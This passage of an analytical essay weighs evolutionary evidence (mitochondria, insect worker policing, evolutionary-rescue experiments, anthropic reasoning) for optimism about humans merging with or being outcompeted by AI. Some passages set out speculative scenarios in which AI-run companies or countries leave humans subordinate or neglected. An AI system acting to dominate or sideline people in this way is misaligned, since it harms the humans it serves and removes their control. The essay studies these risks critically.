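1. Units associate. Cells stay together after dividing, or one species moves in with another. The group has to bring some advantage, such as safety from predators, and enough of it has to reach the cooperators or their relatives. Otherwise cheats, which take the benefits without paying the costs, do better.
2. They divide the labour. This pays when twice the effort on a task gives more than twice the result, or when two tasks interfere with each other. In some cyanobacteria, oxygen from photosynthesis would destroy the enzyme that captures nitrogen, so separate cells do the two jobs.
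3. They lose the ability to reproduce alone. Once a partner performs a function, mutations that destroy the other partner's version of it do little harm, and they accumulate. Some corals, for example, can no longer make the amino acid cysteine and depend on microbes for it.
4. Conflict falls to a low level, either because the members' reproductive interests coincide or because other members stop cheats from profiting.

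The order of these changes can vary, since partners from different species are already specialised when they meet. Biologists understand some of the changes much better than others. West and colleagues found almost no research on why parts lose particular abilities.

The parts lose their independence in every transition under this definition, so finding that loss in the cases is not a discovery. The cases can still show how much the parts lost and what they got in return.

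### Relatives and strangers

The biologist David Queller divided the transitions into two kinds in 1997. Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, compares them roughly like this:

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Units that join | Similar, usually relatives | Different kinds |
| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | Nucleus and mitochondria, genes in chromosomes |
| Early advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
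| Some parts give up reproducing | Yes | No |
| Main control on conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |

A union of humans and AI would be closer to an egalitarian transition, because people and machines are not relatives and have different abilities. Kinship matters because a part that stops reproducing can still pass on its genes through its relatives. A skin cell leaves no descendants, but the egg or sperm cells of the same body carry the same genes. Humans would not pass on their genes through the success of an AI system.

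*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes two ways such a union might come about. In the first, AI systems replicate and evolve as separate lineages and humans become tied to them, which would be an egalitarian transition. In the second, parents pass AI systems on to their children, along with what the systems have learned from the family, until selection acts on human and machine together. Rainey calls this route "autogenic" because the new partner originates inside the human lineage. He presents both routes as speculation, and whether AI belongs among the major transitions is a separate question.

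"Egalitarian" describes who reproduces, and a partner can keep reproducing but still lose control. Rainey argues that evolutionary theory does not guarantee the leading role to the lineage that starts a transition. His example is a company whose routines and accumulated knowledge are stored in AI software. If people copied the software to found new companies, competition would favour the versions that spread best, and each company would tend to keep the employees who complied with its system. Humans could then become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are.

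In the mitochondrial case, the host ended up in charge because it held most of the hereditary information. An optimist can fairly cite this outcome and compare humans to the host, but it is a single event, and in Rainey's company the software holds that information.

### The bacterium that became the mitochondrion

Mitochondria are the compartments in complex cells that release most of the energy from food. According to *MitoCOGs*, they all trace back to one event more than a billion years ago, when a bacterium came to live inside another cell. Most biologists think the host was an archaeon, a member of the other major group of cells without a nucleus. Nobody knows whether the bacterium arrived as a partner, prey or a parasite. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* treats a parasitic start as a reasonable assumption, since several associations that now look beneficial may have begun as infections.

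The free-living relatives of the bacterium that became the mitochondrion have between about 1,300 and several thousand genes. Human mitochondria have 37. Thirteen of these code for proteins, and the other 24 code for RNA molecules that help assemble them. A human mitochondrion contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein, so genes in the cell's nucleus code for about 99% of them.

*Keeping mtDNA in Shape between Generations* explains that, contrary to many textbooks, only a minority of the genes missing from mitochondrial DNA moved to the nucleus. In yeast, about 10% of the nuclear genes for mitochondrial proteins clearly come from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. In mice and humans, about 35% of mitochondrial proteins have good matches in *Rickettsia*, a living relative of that bacterium. These figures may be too low, because a gene can change beyond recognition in a billion years.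 But most of the other proteins seem to come from genes of different origin that took over the bacterium's functions, and much of the bacterium's genome was lost.

The losses were very hard to reverse. Once the nucleus could supply a protein, the mitochondrion's own gene for it was redundant, and mutations could delete it. The host became dependent too, because it stopped generating energy at its own outer membrane. In some single-celled organisms, gene loss continued until the shrunken mitochondria had no DNA.

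The bacterium has done very well by number of copies, though. *Mitochondrial Structure and Bioenergetics in Normal and Disease Conditions* gives a range of 100 to 10,000 copies of mitochondrial DNA per human cell. A human body has roughly three trillion cells with a nucleus, so it contains at least hundreds of trillions of copies. But mitochondria cannot live outside a cell, and the cell largely controls when they divide and breaks down faulty ones. Children inherit mitochondria almost entirely from their mothers, so those in a man's body almost always die with him.

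Some conflict remains. In many plants, mitochondrial genes can stop the plant from making pollen. That harms the plant's reproduction as a male but not the mitochondria, which usually pass to the next generation through seeds.

It is harder to say whether a partner in such a merger benefits. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled what happens after two species have become unable to live apart. A symbiont is the partner that lives inside the host. Each symbiont has a trait *s*, which measures how much it provides to the host, and each host has a trait *h*, which measures how much it extracts from the symbiont. Their reproductive success is

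*W*(host) = e^(*αs* + *δh*)

*W*(symbiont) = e^−(*βs* + *εh*)

where the Greek letters set how strongly each trait matters. Selection pulls *s* in two directions. Inside a single host, symbionts that give less leave more offspring, which pushes *s* down. Between hosts, those with generous symbionts leave more offspring, which pushes *s* up.

In the model, symbionts evolve to exploit their hosts under most conditions, especially when each host contains many symbionts or when they can spread from host to host. Hosts evolve to extract more in return, but often end up no better off than before the two began to evolve together. Symbionts evolve to serve the host only under narrow conditions, chiefly when they pass strictly from parent to offspring and the host population is large. The model reduces each species to one trait and starts after the partners have become inseparable, so it can't show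 whether joining was worthwhile. But it does show that two species can become unable to live without each other even though neither gains, so interdependence is poor evidence of mutual benefit.

Direct measurements are scarce. *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness* (Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues, 2024) combined 20 comparisons from 11 studies of symbionts that help their hosts. On average, the symbionts did not reproduce significantly better with a host than without one. The sample was small and the results varied widely, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit. The method also requires symbionts that researchers can measure outside a host, which rules out mitochondria.

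### The insect worker

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they have functional ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. They almost never do. Biologists usually explain this with Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping when *rB* > *C*. Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is how closely the two are related. A worker passes on copies of her genes indirectly by raising her mother's offspring.

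For honeybees this explanation falls well short. A queen mates with about ten males, so most workers are half-sisters and their average relatedness is only 0.3. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculated how many workers should lay eggs if nothing stopped them. A worker who lays gains the chance of a son, but the colony loses her labour, and this loss matters more as fewer workers remain. In a large colony the two effects balance when the share of workers laying eggs is

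(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

Theory predicts that 54% of honeybee workers would lay eggs if other bees did not destroy those eggs. In colonies where the queen mates only once, relatedness among workers is 0.75 and the predicted share is 14%. In real honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in 1,000 lays eggs.

Policing accounts for most of the difference. Workers find and eat the eggs that other workers lay. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp, and measured policing by how much worse workers' eggs survived than the queen's. A score of 98% means that a worker's egg had one-fiftieth of the chance of a queen's egg. These are five of the ten species:

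| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen | Relatedness among workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 0.75 |
| Red wasp (*Vespula rufa*) | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% | 0.58 |
| European hornet (*Vespa crabro*) | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% | 0.68 |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% | 0.51 |
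| Honeybee (*Apis mellifera*) | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% | 0.30 |

Across all ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective, and the correlation was very strong (−0.94). In colonies with a queen, closely related workers laid most, the opposite of what we would expect if kinship were the main reason for restraint. They laid least only in colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops.

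Ten species is a small sample, but the result held after the researchers accounted for shared ancestry. The comparison with queenless colonies is harder to interpret, because a honeybee queen also gives off chemicals that suppress workers' ovaries. Still, the 36.4% for queenless honeybees is much closer to the predicted 54% than to the 0.07% in colonies with a queen.

Coercion begins before a worker is an adult. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about half of female honeybee larvae would develop into queens if they could determine their own fate. About one in 10,000 does, because adult workers control the food and give most larvae too little to become queens. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, future queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells, so adults can't use food to control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% develop into queens, and the workers kill the surplus.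 Bumblebee workers also sometimes escape control by killing their mother, which stops her from eating their eggs.

Insect societies probably began through close kinship rather than policing. West and colleagues argue that obligate worker castes evolved only where queens mated with one male for life. A worker in such a family is as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring, so she passes on just as many genes by raising siblings if she can raise as many of them. Wenseleers and Ratnieks agree that high relatedness was probably necessary at the start. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts the point about monogamy but thinks conflict existed from the beginning. Even in a monogamous family, a daughter who replaced the queen would gain offspring of her own, while her sisters would get nieces and nephews instead of siblings. On either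 account, close kinship made helping worthwhile before coercion made it nearly universal. Cooperation between humans and AI would have to start without that kinship.

Like mitochondria, worker insects are extremely numerous but have very little autonomy. Ants, termites and the other insects with worker castes are about 2% of known insect species but make up most of the world's insect biomass. In one patch of Amazonian rainforest, they made up more than three-quarters of it. A honeybee colony in summer has tens of thousands of workers, who live for about six weeks, while their queen can live for several years. The queen isn't independent either, since she can't feed her young or found a colony alone. Specialists that can't survive alone are part of what makes the colony so productive, so their dependence helps explain their numbers. A large population therefore doesn't show that the individuals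 in it kept any control over their lives.

### Whether the older forms persist

The coexistence version of the argument concerns organisms that stay outside a transition. Agüera y Arcas's Antikythera chapter lists bacteria, solitary insects and asexual organisms among the forms that newcomers did not replace. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* makes the same point about bacteria and expresses the hope that some possible futures include a niche for humans. The claim that older forms persist is correct for broad categories but much weaker for particular lineages.

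Most asexual animals and plants alive today, including dandelions and some whiptail lizards, descend from sexual ancestors. Biologists think most such lineages are young and die out fairly quickly, with a few exceptions such as bdelloid rotifers, which are tiny animals. Asexual animals and plants therefore still exist largely because sexual species keep producing new asexual lineages, and hardly any are survivors from before sex evolved. Some solitary bees likewise descend from social ancestors.

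Bacteria are better evidence of persistence, because they have existed continuously since before complex cells. But bacteria can survive as a group despite heavy losses among them. Stilianos Louca and colleagues estimated in 2018 that 3 to 5% of bacterial lineages die out every million years, and that most lineages that ever existed are extinct. Such estimates are uncertain because they are inferred from the family trees of living bacteria. The closest free-living relatives of mitochondria may also be extinct. *Mitochondrial Inheritance in Phytopathogenic Fungi* traces mitochondria to a bacterial lineage that is now extinct, whereas *MitoCOGs* places their ancestor near *Rickettsia*, a group of parasites, or SAR11, a group of free-living ocean bacteria.

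The intermediate forms fared worst. Every living eukaryote descends from a last common ancestor that already had a nucleus, mitochondria and sex. Its ancestors had acquired these features over a long period, perhaps hundreds of millions of years. There were probably many side branches that had some of the features but not others, and none has known living descendants.

Several single-celled parasites have only shrunken remnants of mitochondria. Biologists once missed these remnants and thought the parasites were relics from before the merger that produced mitochondria. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues found a eukaryote, originally from the gut of a chinchilla, with no mitochondria at all, but its place in the family tree shows that its ancestors had them and lost them.

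Some of the missing branches may have left chemical traces. In 2023 Jochen Brocks and colleagues reported primitive steroid molecules in rocks between about 1.6 billion and 800 million years old. They argued that early relatives of modern eukaryotes made the molecules, were abundant for most of that time, and then died out. Some bacteria make similar molecules, so the identification isn't certain.

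A list of surviving categories misses all of this. A survival rate is the number of survivors divided by the number that started, and the list contains neither number. It also counts a category as a success if a single member comes through. Suppose a category contains *n* lineages, each with an independent chance *p* of surviving. The chance that the category survives is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a category contains 10,000 lineages and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of surviving, about ten will survive on average, and the category has a more than 99.99% chance of persisting. An observer who looked only at categories would see almost perfect safety even though about 99.9% of lineages had died out. Real lineages share many dangers, so a category's survival is less certain than this, but a category is still more likely to survive than any given lineage in it.

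Humans are one species, so *n* is 1 and the category offers no extra protection. We could instead count human communities, since people live in many places and in many ways. Having many communities would make it more likely that someone survives, but it would not make the outcome good for most people, and it would help little against a danger that reaches every community.

### The best reply for the optimist

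The optimist's best reply starts with what the larger units can do. A tree, a whale or a termite mound depends on cooperation among huge numbers of parts, at a scale no free-living cell or solitary insect could reach. *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* attributes whole new ecosystems, such as coral reefs, to mergers between species. The parts also benefit, since mitochondria get shelter and a steady supply of food, and worker insects' genes spread through their siblings.

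Many organisms that stayed out of a transition also did well. SAR11 bacteria often make up a quarter or more of the microbes in surface seawater, and about 98% of known insect species have no worker caste. Some bacteria gained new places to live, such as the guts of animals. Nothing in the record suggests that organisms must join a larger whole to survive.

This reply supports part of the benign conclusion. Transitions have repeatedly produced wholes with new abilities, and they left room for organisms that lived differently from the newcomers. AI may not leave humans that room, because companies are building it to do the work that people do. Scientific American's article notes that machines don't need oxygen or food, which would reduce competition. But it also describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, one that serves its people's every need and one that spends less on them and more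 on growth, and argues that the second would become more powerful.

For people who work closely with AI, the most encouraging precedents are partnerships that have not become major transitions. Peas, beans and other legumes house bacteria that capture nitrogen for them, and supply more resources to the bacteria that cooperate best. West and colleagues do not count this partnership as a major transition because the plants can still grow and reproduce without the bacteria, and because conflict between the partners persists.

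## Experiments that keep count of the failures

The evidence for the history of life comes only from lineages that lasted long enough to leave a trace, on a planet where life never died out. An experimenter can instead start a hundred populations, treat them all alike and count how many go extinct. *Evolutionary rescue*, a review of theory for conservation and medicine, notes that many experiments track how populations adapt but few let them go extinct.

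### Robots with guaranteed survivors

The best experimental support for creative destruction comes from simulated robots. Lehman and Miikkulainen (*Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, 2015) measured whether repeated mass extinctions increase evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce offspring with new traits.

Their first model is a very simple one in which each organism occupies one niche on a grid of 401 by 401. An organism's evolvability is the probability that it produces offspring that move to a neighbouring niche, and offspring inherit it with occasional small changes. Each niche holds a limited number of organisms, and none can move into a full niche. In runs without extinctions, average evolvability rose while there were empty niches, then levelled off after about 2,000 generations. In other runs, the researchers regularly killed everything outside five randomly chosen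 niches. Evolvability then kept rising, and it ended highest in the runs with the most frequent extinctions.

A lineage spread over many niches is more likely to occupy one of the five picked at random, and the most evolvable lineages spread fastest.

The second model used robots controlled by small neural networks. A wheeled robot had to get through a maze, and a two-legged one had to walk as far as possible without falling. A robot's niche was the square of floor where it ended up. To measure evolvability, the researchers made 200 mutated versions of a robot's controller and counted how many different squares they reached. They ran each condition 60 times, with extinctions every 300, 600 or 900 generations, at random intervals, or never. After 5,000 generations, evolvability was higher in every condition with extinctions, for both robots. Performance improved less consistently. Only the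 600-generation schedule clearly beat the runs without extinctions on both tasks, though no schedule did clearly worse. The best walker came from the 300-generation schedule and went almost twice as far as the best one from the runs without extinctions.

We can't estimate the odds of surviving an extinction from these results, because five niches always survived. Suppose instead that each occupied niche had a small, independent chance of surviving, with five survivors on average. The chance of no survivors would be e^−5, or about 0.7%, per extinction. Over the 16 extinctions in a run on the 300-generation schedule, the chance of losing everything would be about 10%. With an average of two survivors, it would be about 90%. The remaining 10% of runs might well contain excellent walkers, and anyone who saw only those runs would conclude that extinctions are beneficial.

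Lehman and Miikkulainen were studying how extinctions affect evolution if life continues, so it made sense to guarantee survivors. They acknowledge that they exaggerated the severity and frequency of extinctions, and they found that evolvability increased less when they made extinctions milder.

The rule that full niches admit no outsiders matters more, because once the grid fills up, only a disaster can create room. *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, which describes an earlier version of the model, reports that evolvability also rises without extinctions while populations are still spreading. If the seas were rarely full, as Cermeño and colleagues' model suggests, real organisms may seldom have needed extinctions to make room for them. Lehman and Miikkulainen also acknowledge that any benefit goes to the evolutionary process, at the expense of particular species.

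### Yeast in lethal salt

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a population heading for extinction adapts fast enough to survive. Its numbers fall as susceptible members die, then rise as resistant ones multiply, so a graph of population size over time is U-shaped.

Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested this in 2009 by putting hundreds of yeast populations into salt concentrations that normally kill yeast. Some recovered within 25 generations and others died out. No single survival rate describes the result, because the odds depended so strongly on how large a population was at the start. Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, in *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, give the standard formula for the chance of rescue:

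*P* = 1 − e^(−*λp*)

Here *λ* is the expected number of resistant mutants, including those present at the start and those that arise during the decline, and *p* is the chance that each one founds a lasting lineage rather than dying out by chance. Suppose one cell in a million is already resistant, no new mutants arise, and *p* is 1. The chance of rescue is then about 10% for a population of 100,000, 63% for one million, and nearly 100% for ten million. Bell and Gonzalez used the shape of their recovery curves to estimate how common resistant cells had been. The estimate agreed with a separate count and correctly predicted the population size below which rescue became unlikely.

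Even a successful rescue is a catastrophe for most of the population's original members. In the example, 999,999 of every million cells leave no lasting descendants. The population survives because a few unusual members replace the rest.

*Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* reports how many of 95 bacterial populations survived exposure to the antibiotic streptomycin. After 86 hours, 3 of the 47 small populations were alive, compared with 25 of the 48 large ones, which had 7.5 times the volume. If the large populations also had 7.5 times as many resistant cells, the formula predicts that about 39% of them would survive. In fact, 52% did, which is reasonably close given that the prediction is based on only three surviving small populations.

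The same logic may explain why, as Bell (2017) observes in *Evolutionary Rescue*, resistance to antibiotics is nearly universal while resistance to vaccines is almost unknown. He suggests the main reason is that a vaccinated person's immune system attacks germs while they are still rare, whereas doctors give antibiotics after symptoms appear, when the germs are very numerous.

Larger populations aren't always safer. *Surviving environmental change* describes a model in which medium-sized populations run the greatest risk. This can happen when the gene needed for survival is slightly harmful before the environment changes. Until then, selection keeps the gene rare in a larger population, but it can become common by chance in a very small one.

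### Fast change and repeated crises

Haley Lindsey and colleagues (2013) exposed 1,255 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* to the antibiotic rifampicin, raising the dose to the same high level at different speeds. Bell reports that very few populations survived a sudden jump to that level, while most survived a gradual increase.

Time was one reason, and the sequence of mutations was another. Under gradual change, resistance usually came from two or more mutations in sequence. The first protected the bacteria against low doses and spread, and a later one extended the protection to high doses. The researchers rebuilt the intermediate forms and found that the most resistant type could evolve only if the mutations came in a particular order. When the dose jumps suddenly, bacteria with only the first mutation die before they can acquire the second. Benjamin Kerr, who led the laboratory,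 says in Science 2.0's *Dear Mutant Champions* that the two-step path "is not available" to a population put straight into the high dose.

Theory also predicts a limit to how fast a population can adapt to a steadily changing environment. Bell cites an estimate of about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, and much less for very small populations. For human height, that would be less than a centimetre per generation.

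Slower change is usually safer, but Uecker and colleagues describe an experiment in which it hindered adaptation, because the types suited to severe stress died out during the long mild phase. Earlier exposure to stress doesn't reliably toughen a population. *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change* (Gonzalez and Bell, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers kept two species of yeast in various sublethal concentrations of salt for about a hundred generations, then moved them to a lethal one. Baker's yeast did better if it had lived in saltier conditions, but its wild relative did worse.

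Flour beetles provide a more direct test of whether life "thrives on adversity", as The Conversation's essay puts it. Olazcuaga, Lincke and colleagues, in *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue*, compared beetle populations that had once shrunk to a few individuals with populations that had not. When the environment turned harsh, more than 20% of the populations that had shrunk went extinct, while none of the others did. Shrinking to a few individuals removes genetic variation that a population needs to adapt to the next harsh change. In the robot simulations, repeated disasters made lineages better at recovering, but those lineages could not die out while they were improving.

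Outside the laboratory, Bell writes, populations under severe stress from human activity have sometimes adapted but have "much more often" failed to. The species that adapted tend to breed fast and in large numbers. About 500 species had become resistant to insecticides by the mid-1980s. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly was finding male crickets by their song, and within 20 generations the males had evolved wings that could not produce it. Chestnut trees, which take many years to reproduce, seem to have evolved no resistance to a fungus that people accidentally introduced, and they disappeared throughout their range.

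Bell's "much more often" is a judgement, since nobody has a full count. Biologists often overlook populations that vanished before anyone studied them. Successes are also hard to confirm. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* explains that a wild population may recover simply because conditions improved.

### Amoebae that came to need an infection

Rescue experiments usually test whether a population can resist a threat, but the biologist Kwang Jeon watched a population absorb one. In 1966 he found that bacteria had infected a strain of *Amoeba proteus* in his laboratory, with tens of thousands inside each amoeba. Many of the amoebae died, and the others grew slowly and starved easily. Jeon kept culturing the survivors. Within a few years they were growing better and could no longer live without the bacteria.

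Jeon demonstrated this by swapping nuclei between cells. When he put the nucleus of an infected amoeba into an uninfected cell that had lost its own, the cell usually died, but injecting it with the bacteria could save it. When he later infected fresh amoebae on purpose, they became dependent on the bacteria in about 200 generations, or 18 months.

This is the closest anyone has come to watching the start of a merger like the one that produced mitochondria. A deadly infection quickly became a stable partnership, which can reasonably encourage an optimist. But the original infection was an accident, so there is no tally of similar infections that killed every host. The case shows that such a merger can happen fast, but it is very little evidence of how often one succeeds. The amoebae also didn't need the bacteria to begin with, and uninfected amoebae of the same strain went on living without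 them.

A partnership can also be a liability when conditions change. Uecker and colleagues describe an experiment with two strains of *E. coli* that fed each other. Under stress, usually only one strain survived, by becoming self-sufficient. The cooperative strains were more sensitive to the stress than a strain that fed itself. This fits Agüera y Arcas's warning that dependency is a vulnerability.

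### One flask in twelve

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and began growing them under identical conditions. The liquid they grew in contained a little glucose for food and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

The twelve *E. coli* populations evolved alike in most respects. After 50,000 generations, a typical population had become about 70% fitter than the ancestor, and *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that the fitness of any two typically differed by only a few percent. But at about 31,000 generations, one population began to eat citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that it was still the only one to do so 30 years into the experiment.

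Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) asked whether this was a single very rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or whether earlier mutations had made it more likely. Lenski's group had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so they could thaw bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. The ancestor never evolved to use citrate in these replays. Some later bacteria did, though rarely, and all came from samples frozen after about 20,000 generations. So the innovation seems to have depended on a history that the other eleven populations didn't share.

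Critics think the experiment exaggerates the role of chance. Minnich and Hovde argue in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a key gene, and that with another common strain all twelve flasks would probably have evolved to use citrate quickly. If they are right, the one-in-twelve figure reflects the strain more than innovation in general. But their objection also implies that a detail of the starting point can decide whether a major innovation is nearly certain or very rare. This is a problem for Smart, who expects the same great transitions on every Earth-like planet.

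The citrate eaters became dominant in that flask, but the older type lived beside them for more than 10,000 generations on glucose and the newcomers' waste before dying out. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Lenski's group restarted the population 40 times from samples frozen before the extinction, and the older type survived all 500 generations of every replay. The researchers concluded that competition hadn't made the extinction inevitable and that an accidental disturbance in the laboratory had probably caused it. The 10,000 generations of coexistence support the coexistence version of the argument, but the older type had become a small minority, and one unrecorded accident was apparently enough to eliminate it.

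### Self-copying programs from random code

The ratchet version of the argument depends on complexity arising readily, and Agüera y Arcas has experimental evidence that it can. In *Computational Life* (2024), he and his colleagues filled a computer with thousands of short tapes, each holding 64 bytes of random data. The computer repeatedly picked two tapes, joined them end to end and ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself. It then separated the tapes and put them back. Most of the bytes did nothing, and the researchers used no score to favor some tapes over others.

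Very little happens for a long time. Then, often after millions of interactions, a piece of code appears that copies itself onto whatever tape it interacts with, and it soon takes over. More complicated programs follow. Self-copying code tended to arise even when the researchers added no random mutations, because the tapes altered one another.

Self-copying programs did not arise under every set of rules. The team saw none emerge in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the interpreter, which carries out the instructions, is fixed from outside. Chemistry had no such designer, so applying the tape results to the origin of life requires a large extrapolation.

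Still, the experiment makes it more plausible that self-copying, and some of the complexity that follows, can arise without extraordinary luck. That supports the ratchet version's claim about complexity, but not its claim that the results are good. Because the tapes have a fixed length, every new copy erases what was there before, and a successful replicator wipes out almost all the original tapes. Later complexity isn't necessarily benign either. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes Tierra, an earlier system in which Thomas Ray released a self-copying program he had written. Its descendants evolved both symbiosis and parasitism.

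### The odds for incumbents

In the rescue experiments, incumbents usually did worst when change was both severe and sudden, and small populations with little variety fared worst of all. Large numbers help yeast because some cells happen to carry a mutation that protects them from salt. Humans are also numerous and varied, but it is hard to say what the equivalent protection against AI would be. And humans breed too slowly for genetic evolution to rescue them from a transition that takes a few decades. Yeast can go through 25 generations in days, whereas people would need about 600 years.

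People would have to adapt through institutions, technology and changes of habit, and none of these experiments includes anything like that. This is the strongest reason not to apply the experiments' survival rates to society. People can try to foresee a change and agree to slow it down, which yeast exposed to salt can't do.

But salt doesn't compete with yeast for anything. Uecker and colleagues report that a competing species made it harder for a single-celled alga to adapt to salty water. They also cite a model in which a species threatened by an invading competitor is more likely to survive by adapting if the invasion is slow. A capable AI could be more like a competitor than like salt, although companies design it and, for now, people can change it.

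The survival percentages shouldn't be applied to planets or societies. Researchers choose doses that kill some populations and spare others, because an experiment in which everything lives or everything dies teaches them little. A survival rate of 52% therefore partly reflects how much streptomycin they used. A planet also has millions of species in very different habitats, so wiping out all of its life is far harder than sterilising a flask. But the relevant risk for humans is the loss of a single species, which happens much more easily.

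## What a survivor's record can prove

Researchers who put yeast into lethal salt can count the flasks in which everything died, but nobody can count the planets where life died out. It's therefore unclear how far a long run of survivals supports premise 4 of the argument from deep history, that upheavals tend to turn out well.

The everyday version of this problem is survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by the cases that survived it. Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of a man who seeks out ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack in 100 years. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he chose people who were already 100, and he would probably have found some even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them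 had reached 100, he would have good evidence for it. The medical records could be identical in both cases, so the strength of the evidence depends on how he chose the people. Much of the dispute over Earth's record is about which of these two samples it resembles.

### Bostrom's argument

The man could correct his mistake by looking up death certificates. An observation selection effect is harder to correct because it filters out every history that doesn't produce observers. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* compares such filters to a fishing net that can't hold small fish. If every fish in the catch is longer than six inches, that is no evidence about whether the pond contains shorter ones. Likewise, where life died out early, nobody is around to record it.

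Bostrom used this filter against the Panglossian view. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it went extinct before any creature could wonder about its origins. Observers on the other 0.1% would still look back on an unbroken record of success, just as people on Earth do. Bostrom concludes that this record doesn't support the Panglossian view at all, because observers would see it whether life usually flourished or usually died out. He allows that a much more detailed study of evolution might get around the filter, but he doesn't attempt one.

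### Five upheavals and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the filter. It says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis ÷ its probability on the second)

The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose that on a "kind" hypothesis, life has a 0.9 chance of coming through each great upheaval and remaining on course to produce observers. On a "harsh" hypothesis the chance is 0.1. Earth has come through five upheavals, and each was independent of the others. The naive likelihood ratio is

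0.9^5 / 0.1^5 = 0.59049 / 0.00001 = 59,049

Someone who started out undecided should be more than 99.99% sure of the kind hypothesis and put the chance of surviving a sixth upheaval at 90%. Even a sceptic who at first gave the kind hypothesis one chance in 1,000 should end up about 98% sure of it and put the chance of surviving the sixth at 89%.

If observers must find five survivals in their past under either hypothesis, the evidence has a probability of 1 under both, so the ratio is 1 to 1. The undecided person stays undecided and puts the chance of surviving a sixth upheaval at 50%, while the sceptic puts it at 10%.

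The numbers are invented, and real upheavals would not all be equally dangerous. "Survival" also means only that something lived on and eventually led to observers, which is a much weaker condition than turning out well. The end-Cretaceous extinction therefore counts as a success in both calculations, even though it killed all the dinosaurs except birds.

### Which observers to count

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, each weighted by their chance of existing.

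LessWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption* illustrates the second rule with a coin flip that creates one observer on heads and two on tails. The three possible observers are equally likely to exist, so an observer who follows self-indication assigns a probability of one third to being each of them. Two of them exist only on tails, so the observer should think tails twice as likely as heads. Self-sampling leaves the odds even, because at least one observer exists either way.

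The two rules give different results in a universe where life begins on a million planets. On the kind hypothesis, about 590,000 of those planets make it through all five upheavals and produce observers. On the harsh hypothesis, about ten do. Self-indication favours each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it predicts, which restores the naive ratio of 59,049 to 1 for the kind hypothesis. Under self-sampling, the number of observers makes no difference. Every observer in either universe has five survivals in the past, so the ratio is 1 to 1, as Bostrom's argument requires.

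But self-sampling gives that answer only if there are many planets. If life began on only one planet, the chance that anyone exists is 59% on the kind hypothesis and 0.001% on the harsh one. The usual way of applying the rule takes this difference into account, so the ratio is again 59,049 to 1. As the number of planets grows, observers become nearly certain to exist somewhere under either hypothesis, and the ratio drops to about 100 to 1 for 1,000 planets, 1.6 to 1 for 100,000, and almost exactly 1 to 1 for a million.

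The result also depends on which observers the pool includes. Suppose that every surviving planet has the same population in each period between upheavals. If the pool includes everyone who will live after a sixth, seventh or later upheaval, then only 10% of observers live between the fifth and the sixth on the kind hypothesis, compared with 90% on the harsh one. Finding yourself there favours the harsh hypothesis by 9 to 1. This is a version of the doomsday argument, according to which people's early place in history is evidence that history will probably be short. If the pool instead leaves out future observers and includes the animals that lived before and between the earlier upheavals, the evidence favours the kind hypothesis by about 14,000 to 1, because in a harsh universe hardly any members of that pool would live as late as we do.

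| Way of reasoning (a million planets, even odds at the start) | Kind : harsh | Chance of surviving a sixth upheaval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 59,049 : 1 | 90% |
| Self-sampling, only observers between the fifth and sixth upheavals | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Self-sampling, later observers included | 1 : 9 | 18% |
| Self-sampling, earlier animals included, later observers left out | 14,000 : 1 | 90% |

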